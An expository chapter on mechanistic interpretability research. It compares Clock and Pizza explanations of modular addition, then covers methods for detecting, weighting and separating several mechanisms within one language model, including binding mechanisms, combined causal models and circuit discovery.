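Clock and Pizza predict different logits for the same inputs, so as formulas they are different algorithms. But trained networks may not divide into Clocks and Pizzas, as a team based mainly at McGill University and the research institute Mila argues in two papers. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as versions of one procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group that includes all five people from the first paper, go further. They argue that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention learn the same internal representation, and that the Clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

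Zhong and colleagues' original result seemed to contradict the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If that hypothesis fails even for modular addition, reverse-engineering one network may reveal little about others.

### Adding by remainders

The *Chinese Remainder Theorem* concerns numbers that split into factors with no common divisor, such as $91 = 7 \times 13$. Every number from 0 to 90 has its own pair of remainders after division by 7 and by 13, so a calculation modulo 91 can proceed separately for each factor. Take $40 + 61$:

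- Modulo 7, both numbers leave 5, and $5 + 5 = 10$ leaves 3.
- Modulo 13, they leave 1 and 9, which add up to 10.

The number 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, and it is the right answer ($101 - 91$).

Each condition selects a *coset*, here a set of numbers with the same remainder. The networks in the previous section used $p = 59$, which can't be split this way because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, moving one place means adding the step $d$ for which $kd$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. The table lists the numbers within two places of 8 on the three main circles of Model A, the Pizza network.

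| Frequency | Step | Numbers within two places of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 53, 1, 8, 15, 22 |
| 3 | 20 | 27, 47, 8, 28, 48 |
| 44 | 55 | 16, 12, 8, 4, 0 |

Only 8 appears in all three rows. Real neurons respond to a much wider stretch of each circle, so the network adds up the contributions from all the circles rather than intersecting exact sets. In this *approximate Chinese Remainder* procedure, the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

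McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs for this grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of possible answers. Suppose each circle gives the right answer a score of 1. For $n = 59$, their bound implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other. For $n = 5{,}900$, eight frequencies have the same chance of giving a lead of 0.8. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically, both with each type of attention and without attention.

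This description doesn't specify how a network computes each circle's contribution. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a standard graph-exploration method that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features. An ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza would therefore both count as instances of the procedure, so this paper alone doesn't contradict the original distinction between them.

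The procedure does exclude some networks. One-layer networks without learned embeddings use about $n/2$ frequencies, far more than the logarithmic number.

### Equal phases and independent phases

The stronger claim depends on the *simple neuron* model. It assumes that each neuron in the first MLP layer has the following value before ReLU:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

The two phases, $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$, determine which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron responds to most. McCracken and colleagues fitted this form to MLPs and transformers trained with many learning rates and weight decays. The form matched the first layer closely, and replacing neurons with their fitted versions usually left the network's accuracy intact. In deeper transformers, fitting neurons after the first layer also required terms that depend on $a + b$, such as $\cos(w(a+b))$.

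Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove what follows for a group of simple neurons with the same frequency. If each neuron's two phases are equal, so that $\phi_L = \phi_R = \phi$, the formula expands to

$$N(a,b) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

The two brackets are the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, which is twice the midpoint that Pizza uses. The values of the neurons in the group depend only on these two numbers, however many neurons there are. The points for all input pairs lie in a disc.

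If the phases are independent, the neurons' values depend on $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$. The points then form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each input. Adding the two circles' coordinates maps the torus onto the disc and loses the information about opposite pairs that Pizza lacks.

The theorem separates networks more sharply than is possible in practice, because trained phases are never exactly equal. If a neuron's phases differ by $\delta$, a fraction $\cos^2(\delta/2)$ of its variance still lies in the disc's two dimensions. For a difference of 10 degrees, that fraction is 99.2%, so the result is still a disc for most purposes.

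Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly remark that the Clock representation cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions, but those assumptions exclude it from the start. A neuron that reads a Clock's angle sum has the value $\cos(w(a+b) + \phi)$, which no sum of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$ can reproduce. The evidence against Clock therefore has to come from how closely trained neurons fit the model, not from the theorem.

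### The disc in the original models

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Pizza and one Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and ran a principal component analysis on the neurons of a single frequency in each.

Two types of network without attention served as comparisons. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings before the first layer, so it has to produce a disc. MLP-Concat receives the embeddings side by side, so it can produce a torus. In the Pizza, Clock and MLP-Add networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. MLP-Concat needed four components, each explaining about 25%.

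An ideal Clock would have put every point on the rim of a circle. In the downloaded Clock, the neurons also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, a dependence that Zhong and colleagues had associated with Pizza. This is strong evidence that a network classified as a Clock can have a Pizza-like first layer, although it comes from only one frequency in one model.

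It is also hard to reconcile with Model B, the Clock network from the previous section, whose gradient symmetricity was only 33%, when adding the embeddings should give 100%. The two tests may give different results because principal components describe a network's values on real inputs, while gradients describe its response to small changes in the embeddings, which can move them off the circle. For example, $E_a + E_b$ and $\lVert E_b \rVert^2 E_a + E_b$ are equal whenever $E_b$ has length 1, but they have different gradients. Attention could produce such a difference, but nobody has shown that it does here.

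### Phase-alignment distributions

To compare many networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues introduced the *phase-alignment distribution*. They train a network from a random seed, pick a neuron at random and record the input pair $(a, b)$ that activates it most. Repeating this over many networks gives a distribution of pairs for each architecture. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks at $a = b$, so pairs concentrated along that diagonal indicate discs.

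They measured the difference between two distributions with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is zero when the distributions match and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart. The discrepancy between the two attention types is 0.0237 in a figure caption but 0.0338 in an appendix table. The values below come from the table.

| Architectures compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.034 |
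| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 |
| MLP-Add and trainable attention | 0.124 |
| MLP-Concat and trainable attention | 0.172 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 |

By either figure, the two attention types are much closer to each other than to anything else. The difference between them is still statistically significant, and both spread further from the diagonal than MLP-Add. The paper is also inconsistent about the sample size. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, while the appendix gives 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. Either sample size is large, so the discrepancy matters more for repeating the experiment than for the conclusion.

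A phase-alignment distribution can separate discs from tori, but it can't detect a Clock neuron. Such a neuron computes $\cos(w(a+b) + \phi)$, so it is equally active for all 59 pairs with the same sum. The procedure records only one of these pairs and treats it as the neuron's phases, and nothing in its output shows that the simple neuron model is wrong.

### Counting holes

The researchers trained 100 seeds of each model with one, two and three layers, then computed *Betti numbers*. The three numbers below count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order.

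| Shape | Betti numbers |
|---|---|
| Disc | (1, 0, 0) |
| Circle | (1, 1, 0) |
| Torus | (1, 2, 1) |

In the first layer, MLP-Add and both attention types mostly produced discs, while MLP-Concat produced tori. In later layers, MLP-Add and the attention networks had either discs or circles, and MLP-Concat changed directly from tori to circles. The two attention types gave nearly identical results, except that trainable attention had fewer discs in the later layers.

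Unlike the phase-alignment distributions, this test could have revealed a Clock, because an ideal Clock would show a circle in the first layer. The method has trouble detecting small holes. When the researchers checked apparent discs in the logits by hand, each was a ring with a small hole. But an ideal Clock's circle has a large hole, so this weakness is unlikely to explain the first-layer discs.

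### Differences that remain

An appendix to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' paper weakens the claim that the two attention types are the same. In it, they recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two metrics for their own networks. The discrepancy between constant and trainable attention was 0.208 for distance irrelevance and 0.775 for gradient symmetricity. They label the second value a "very strong difference" in their table, but conclude in the text that the two types are very close under all metrics.

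The same passage concludes that the attention networks are "far from vector addition", although the main text says that they learn the vector-addition disc. The choice of measure may explain part of this contradiction. Maximum mean discrepancy reflects how easily one can tell two distributions apart, not how far apart they are in practice. MLP-Add always has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 100%, so a group of networks that consistently scored 99% would be easy to distinguish from it. The 0.775 is harder to explain this way, because the networks with trainable attention have widely spread scores. Neither metric sorts every network correctly, but on average trainable attention changes how the logits respond to the two inputs.

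The appendix also reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with trainable attention combine the simple form with a second term that depends on $a + b$. This term requires multiplying the inputs, so a minority of neurons do perform Clock's characteristic operation. The researchers describe attention as too weak a nonlinearity to give every neuron this form.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues take a milder position in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They write that both architectures contain both motifs, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and the logits. The Clock interactions in the logits don't help to separate the candidates, because any network that adds correctly with circles needs logits that depend on $a + b - c$, whichever algorithm it uses.

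Training settings could also affect the comparison. The networks with trainable attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention. Their similarity is more impressive given this gap, but their remaining differences may not come from attention. Both types had 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, twice as many as Nanda and colleagues' Clock model. Zhong and colleagues argued that more capable linear layers favour Pizza, so a large MLP might favour it too. McCracken and colleagues tested many learning rates and weight decays, which makes it less likely that the first-layer result depends on one particular setting.

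### How general the neuron model is

Other work supports the simple neuron model for networks without attention. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a trained two-layer network settled on a single frequency, and that the phase of its effect on the logits (its output phase) equalled the sum of its two input phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses neurons with one input phase and finds that the output phase settles at twice that value, which is the same rule when the two input phases are equal. Both papers call this match between input and output phases "phase alignment", whereas a phase-alignment distribution concerns the match between the two input phases.

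But training doesn't have to produce simple neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on modular addition need not settle on one frequency. The result concerns one neuron in isolation, so it doesn't contradict the fits to full networks, but it does mean that researchers should check the fit in each new setting before relying on the disc and torus theorem.

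### Choosing a level of description

The two sides partly disagree because they compare networks at different levels of detail.

| What the researcher compares | Networks with constant and trainable attention |
|---|---|
| The function | Same: both add modulo 59 |
| The overall procedure | Same: both combine approximate cosets from a few circles |
| The first hidden layer | Mostly the same: a disc, with some Clock-like neurons under trainable attention |
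| The response of the logits to each embedding | Different on average, with overlap |
| Errors when only one circle remains | Different in Models A and B |
| The frequencies | Vary between training runs |

At a high enough level of description, agreement between the networks is almost guaranteed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four architectures approximate one map from the torus to the circle, through different intermediate shapes. That map is the angle-addition formula that defines Clock. Any network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with the right point on the circle has to approximate it, including an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza. In their appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the procedure they say the networks share at Marr's computational level, which is above the level of algorithms.

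The right level of description depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Knowing the shared procedure is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. It isn't enough to predict which inputs will fail when an ablation leaves one circle, because only Pizza fails on opposite pairs. Researchers who claim that two networks use the same algorithm should therefore name the measurements on which the networks agree. I would describe the two types of attention network as variants of one procedure, with a largely shared first layer but not identical mechanisms.

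### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman proposes comparing only what stays the same across training runs. His method looks for an *algorithmic core*, a small set of directions in a model's activations that is both sufficient for the task and necessary for it. It has three steps:

1. Find the directions along which the activations vary strongly and to which the output is sensitive.
2. Keep only those directions and check that the model still works, then remove them and check that it fails.
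3. Fit a matrix that describes how the activations change from one step of the task to the next, and compute its eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

He applied it to three one-layer transformers trained on the same four-state Markov chain. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each model's 64-dimensional hidden state contained a three-dimensional core, and the cores of different models were nearly at right angles. Yet the information in the cores matched across models, with correlations near 0.99, and each model's eigenvalues were close to those of the chain. Comparing the weights or directions directly would have made the models look like three unrelated solutions.

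Schiffman also trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and fitted a matrix for the step "add 1". When the models began to generalise, the matrix's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so adding 1 had become a rotation. All three models used rotations, but at different frequencies. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and the models acquired nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies, although the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable. A description that lists frequencies would change during this period even though the network was still adding by rotation. Training therefore doesn't always end at the logarithmic number of frequencies, even though that number is enough for the task.

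However, these eigenvalues can't settle the dispute. Clock and Pizza both end with the answer on a circle, where adding 1 is a rotation, so an analysis that keeps only the rotations can't distinguish them.

### Multiplication in disguise

A poor choice of coordinates can also make two networks appear to use different algorithms. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used every frequency, rather than the few used in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the design and settings of Nanda and colleagues. It traced the earlier result to the order in which the numbers were listed.

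Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its *discrete logarithm*. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, $9 = 3^2$ and $27 = 3^3$, so their product is $3^5 = 243$, which equals 17 modulo 113. Nguyen sorted the numbers' embeddings by exponent instead of by numerical value and repeated the frequency analysis. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how concentrated the frequencies are, from 0 (evenly spread) towards 1 (concentrated in a few).

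| Measurement | Sorted by size | Sorted by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Prominent frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 shows only whether the exponent is even or odd, so it picks out an exact coset. Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes and in about 80% of random seeds for 113.

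These results make it likely that the network turns multiplication into addition, using the embeddings as a lookup table for the exponents. They are weaker evidence for Clock in particular, since Pizza would use the same circles. Some neurons responded in diagonal stripes after sorting, as they would if they depended on the sum of the exponents, but Nguyen doesn't report how many did or test the algorithm with ablations.

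Relabelling the inputs carries the same risk as the unrestricted alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, because a researcher who tries enough orderings may find a pattern in anything. Nguyen's ordering is safer because it comes from the algebra of the task. Any of 47 other numbers could replace 3 as the base, and changing the base only renames the frequencies. An untrained network with its embeddings sorted by exponent would again be a useful control.

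## Finding and weighing several mechanisms in one model

A network near the boundary between Clock and Pizza can get intermediate scores on both metrics, but these scores don't show whether it contains both algorithms. If the evidence suggests a mixture, the researcher must determine how the mechanisms divide the computation before estimating how much each contributes.

### How mechanisms share the work

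Mechanisms can coexist in one model in several ways:

- **Routing:** the model uses different mechanisms on different inputs. For example, some of the parentheses models seem to apply FIRST-SYMBOL only to unfamiliar strings.
- **Blending:** several mechanisms contribute to the output on the same input. Modular addition networks do this when they perform the same addition on several circles at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.
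- **Redundancy:** two mechanisms can each produce the answer alone. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

A researcher who has located two mechanisms, A and B, can distinguish these arrangements by ablating each one alone and then both together. Each invented number below is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

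| Arrangement | Both intact | Only A intact | Only B intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Routing, inputs that use A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Routing, inputs that use B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If two thirds of the inputs use A, the averages under routing are 6, 4, 2 and 0, the same as under blending, so the researcher has to look at the margins for individual inputs. In real models the numbers will be less tidy, because later layers don't just add up what they receive.

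### Estimating a weight from the answers

Often the researcher has only the model's answers. Suppose candidate A predicts that a model will give a certain answer on 95% of the diagnostic inputs, candidate B predicts 5%, and the model does so on 80%. If $w$ is the weight of A in a mixture of the two, then

$$0.95w + 0.05(1-w) = 0.80, \qquad w = \frac{0.80 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} \approx 0.83.$$

The denominator is the gap between the two predictions, so the weight is precise only if the candidates disagree strongly. With 100 independent inputs, the 80% score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which gives the weight a standard error of 4.4 points. If the candidates had predicted 90% and 80%, the same error in the score would have given the weight a standard error of 40 points. A weight far below 0 or above 1 suggests that a candidate is missing or wrongly specified.

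But a weight of 0.83 doesn't establish that the model mixes two algorithms. The model could route 83% of the inputs to A and the rest to B. It could blend both on every input, with A usually outweighing B. Or it could use only A but make mistakes on 20% of the inputs instead of the expected 5%. The weight is the share of inputs handled by A only if the model routes. If the model blends, the weight summarises how often A outweighs B, and if it uses only A, the weight doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

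Further tests can separate these explanations:

| Test | Routing | Blending | One noisy algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the wrong answers with B's predictions | Mostly match | Often match | Match only by chance |
| Split the inputs by a property such as length | The right split gives about 95% and 5% | The score may change gradually with the property | About 80% in every group, if errors are random |
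| Plot the logit margin between A's answer and B's | Two clusters | Often a continuous spread | No link to the strength of B's evidence |
| Ablate B's suspected mechanism | Changes only the inputs that use B | Shifts the margin on most inputs | Changes nothing specific to B |

Comparing wrong answers requires more than two possible answers, because with only two, any answer that differs from A's matches B's. With ten, random mistakes would match B's prediction only about one time in nine. When splitting the inputs, the researcher should choose the property on one half of the data and test it on the other, because a search through enough properties will always find one that appears to separate the answers. Even then, a single noisy algorithm could produce a difference between groups, for instance by making more mistakes on long inputs than short ones, so the difference supports routing only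 if the answers in the low-scoring group match B's predictions.

### The scale of the mixture

When candidates predict probabilities, the weight also depends on how the researcher combines them. Suppose A gives an answer a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.5, and the model gives it 0.7. On the probability scale, the model is exactly halfway between them:

$$w = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{0.9 - 0.5} = 0.50.$$

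On the scale of log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the three values are 2.20, 0 and 0.85, which gives

$$w = \frac{0.85 - 0}{2.20 - 0} \approx 0.39.$$

A mechanism's weight can be correctly calculated in either log-odds or probabilities, so a reported weight means little without its scale. Log-odds are the natural choice if the mechanisms add their contributions to the logits, and probabilities are natural if the model sends different inputs to different mechanisms and the researcher averages over them. For example, if half the outputs are 0.9 and half are 0.5, the average is 0.7. The weights that Park and colleagues fitted to in-context predictors combine probabilities.

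A second input can show which scale fits better. If A predicts 0.99 and B again predicts 0.5, a constant weight of 0.50 on probabilities gives an output of about 0.75, while one of 0.39 on log-odds gives about 0.85. If neither scale gives a stable weight over many inputs, the mixture probably changes with the input.

### Retrieving an item from a list

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, measured a mixture whose weights change in this way. They studied how language models answer questions such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" To answer, a model has to keep track of which items belong together, which researchers call *binding*. The study compares three mechanisms:

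- The *positional* mechanism stores the position of Tim's clause, which is fourth, and retrieves the drink or food in that clause.
- The *lexical* mechanism stores the name "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to the word "tea" itself and follows it back to that word.

The reflexive mechanism seems circular, since the model must already have found "tea" to point to it. It makes more sense for the question "Who loves tea?" These models process text from left to right, so the position of "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later. But the position of "tea" can receive a pointer to "Tim". When the question mentions tea, the model can follow that pointer to "Tim".

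All three mechanisms give the right answer on ordinary prompts. To distinguish them, the researchers used interchange interventions with a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream vector at the last token of this prompt into the run on the first prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism would then give a different answer.

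| What the copied vector supplies | Predicted answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position 2 | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

One of these predictions is ambiguous. The second prompt's answer is also "pie", so the model would say "pie" if the copied vector already contained the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by replacing the second prompt's answer with "cod", which doesn't appear in the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" after the usual swap, as expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. It did answer "cod" when they made the swap one layer later, which rules out the explanation that the model avoids naming items missing from the text.

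### How the weights change with position

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the position it indicated, so the model seems to represent position only imprecisely there.

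The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more in the middle of the list. In tasks with three items per group, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument, the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last, and both contributed when the answer came second.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that earlier evidence for a purely positional mechanism came mainly from lists of two or three groups. Such lists have little or no middle, so the other two mechanisms would be hard to detect in them.

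To describe the mixture, the researchers fitted a formula for the logit of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ is a quadratic function of $i_P$. Each of the other two terms raises the logit of a single group by an amount that depends on that group's position in the list. For 20 groups, this gives 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three numbers for the width.

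Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They used 70% of these averages to fit the formula and kept the rest for validation and testing. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. The score is the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

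| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Oracle: measured positional curve instead of the bell curve | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of the bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
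| Bell-curve positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula comes close to the oracle, so the bell curve describes the positional mechanism well. Removing the lexical term makes almost no difference when the answer is the first item, and removing the reflexive term makes little difference when it is the last. The researchers emphasise the older view's low average score of 0.44, but much of that failure comes from its assumption that position is exact. The fairer comparison is with the bell curve alone, which scores between 0.69 and 0.84, still well below the full formula.

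Because the formula predicts averages over 150 swaps, a good fit doesn't show whether the model blends the mechanisms on each prompt or routes each prompt to one of them. Another experiment favours blending. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the lexical or reflexive mechanism had nothing to retrieve, the model's answers followed the positional mechanism, with errors clustered around the position it indicated. Positional information must therefore be available even on prompts where another mechanism would normally determine the answer. The positional mechanism could instead be a backup, but the result is hard to reconcile with pure routing.

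The mechanisms also affect each other. The lexical mechanism contributes more when its target is near the positional mechanism's target, and less when it is near the reflexive mechanism's. The formula only adds the three terms, so its weights average over these interactions. The weights also describe conflicts that the swaps created, whereas the three mechanisms agree on ordinary prompts. When the researchers made two mechanisms agree during a swap, the model consistently gave their shared answer.

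The mechanisms' weights also vary with the input. Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional information was almost gone for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Assigning inputs to different causal models

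The formula for binding builds on a method that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger introduced in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The original method assigns each input to one candidate, so it describes routing.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10. They then used distributed alignment search to test what each layer stores. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, candidate algorithms that store a partial sum, such as $X + Y$, matched the model's output after some swaps but not others.

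If 70% of the swaps succeed, the candidate could be right for most inputs or misleading for all of them. A combined causal model represents the first possibility by specifying which candidate applies to each input. In one such model, for example, the network computes $X + Y$ first when $X \le 3$, computes $Y + Z$ first when $X$ is 4 to 6, and adds all three numbers at once when $X$ is larger. On each input, only the variables of the chosen candidate are active.

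The researchers didn't guess the division in advance. They searched for it as follows:

1. For each candidate, test swaps between every pair of inputs, in both directions. Each pair scores 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. Starting with the inputs that do best overall, build the largest group whose average score stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest group, set those inputs aside, and repeat with the rest.
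4. Assign any remaining inputs to a trivial candidate that stores only the final total.

The trivial candidate always passes because it specifies no intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both *faithfulness*, which is the interchange intervention accuracy, and *strength*, which is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial candidate. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used an earlier version of the idea. It looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds, so a single failure excluded a pair of inputs. The newer method lets the researcher accept some failures to cover more inputs.

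At high faithfulness thresholds, combinations covered more inputs than single candidates did. On a second task, evaluating short true/false expressions, one combination covered 75% of the 64 possible inputs with perfect faithfulness, while its components each covered 50% or less. At a threshold of 0.8, every single candidate and every combination covered all the inputs, so there was no reason to prefer a combination.

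These gains need a control because the search selects inputs on which a candidate already does well, so it will find some favourable groups even if the successes are random. Repeating the search with shuffled scores would show how much coverage to expect by chance. A simple rule that predicts the group of a new input, such as $X \le 3$, would be stronger evidence of routing than a list of inputs.

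Inputs in different groups at one layer can also share the same algorithm. GPT-2 could always compute $X + Y$ first but finish this step at layer 6 for some inputs and layer 8 for others. The search would then put these inputs in separate groups at layer 7. Repeating the analysis at neighbouring layers would show whether the groups differ in algorithm or only in timing.

### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

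In the cases so far, the researcher knew which mechanisms to look for. Automated circuit discovery doesn't require a list of candidates, but it can merge several mechanisms without any sign of this in the result. A *circuit* is a small part of the network that preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated. It is made up of *edges*, the connections between components such as attention heads and MLP layers.

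A typical method estimates how much each edge matters on each example, averages these estimates over the dataset, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Researchers then measure the circuit's faithfulness,

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and "nothing" means that they have ablated the whole circuit too. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. (This faithfulness is a different measure from the swap accuracy that Pîslar and colleagues call by the same name.)

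Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset. The table shows their results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

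The separate circuits for addition and binding barely work on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for each. But the mixed data produced a single circuit that does well on both, and a researcher who saw only that circuit's scores could easily conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks.

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appear in both the addition circuit and the binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition. Many of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary, which helps explain how two mechanisms fit within the same number of edges.

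Merging doesn't always happen. With a cruder edge-scoring method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding. That method reproduced the main result in seven of nine comparisons.

The researchers then looked for several mechanisms within single tasks. They took 136 pairs of task variants, such as questions about different positions in a list, and tested each variant's circuit on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs. Only one transferred in 86, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Neither transferred in the remaining seven, which are the only pairs that give strong evidence of different mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits the evidence that the binding mechanisms change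 with position.

### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the examples into groups first and then finding a circuit for each group. They describe each example by the edges that matter most for it, compress each description to 20 numbers, and apply a standard clustering algorithm, without using the task labels.

When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. But in GPT-2 the method divided two tasks into seven clusters, so the number of clusters is not a reliable count of mechanisms.

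Within a single task, the researchers set the number of clusters to the known number of variants. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the clusters largely separated the variants. The circuits from these clusters showed a clear division in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in another, while groups chosen at random showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

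Researchers can therefore use the method to decide where to look for routing, at least when the mechanisms differ strongly. It is less suited to blending, because if three mechanisms contribute to every answer, the important edges are much the same in every example, and grouping the examples will not separate the mechanisms. Researchers then need swaps for which the mechanisms predict different answers, like those in the binding experiments.

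### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Some models may combine so many mechanisms that weighing each one is impractical. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reach this conclusion about arithmetic in four language models. They argue that the models combine many simple rules, which they call a *bag of heuristics*, rather than memorising every sum or following one general algorithm.

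The main example is Llama3-8B, which treats each number up to 1,000 as one token. Activation patching showed that about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers (1.5% of the layer) were enough for the model to answer most of the prompts. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. For instance, one is active in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of answers in that range.

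Together, a few such rules can identify an answer. For "226 − 68 =", suppose one neuron slightly raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another does so for results ending in 8, and a third for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third. The right answer gets the largest total increase because all three neurons raise its logit. This arrangement combines routing and blending, because each neuron responds only to certain inputs but several contribute to every answer.

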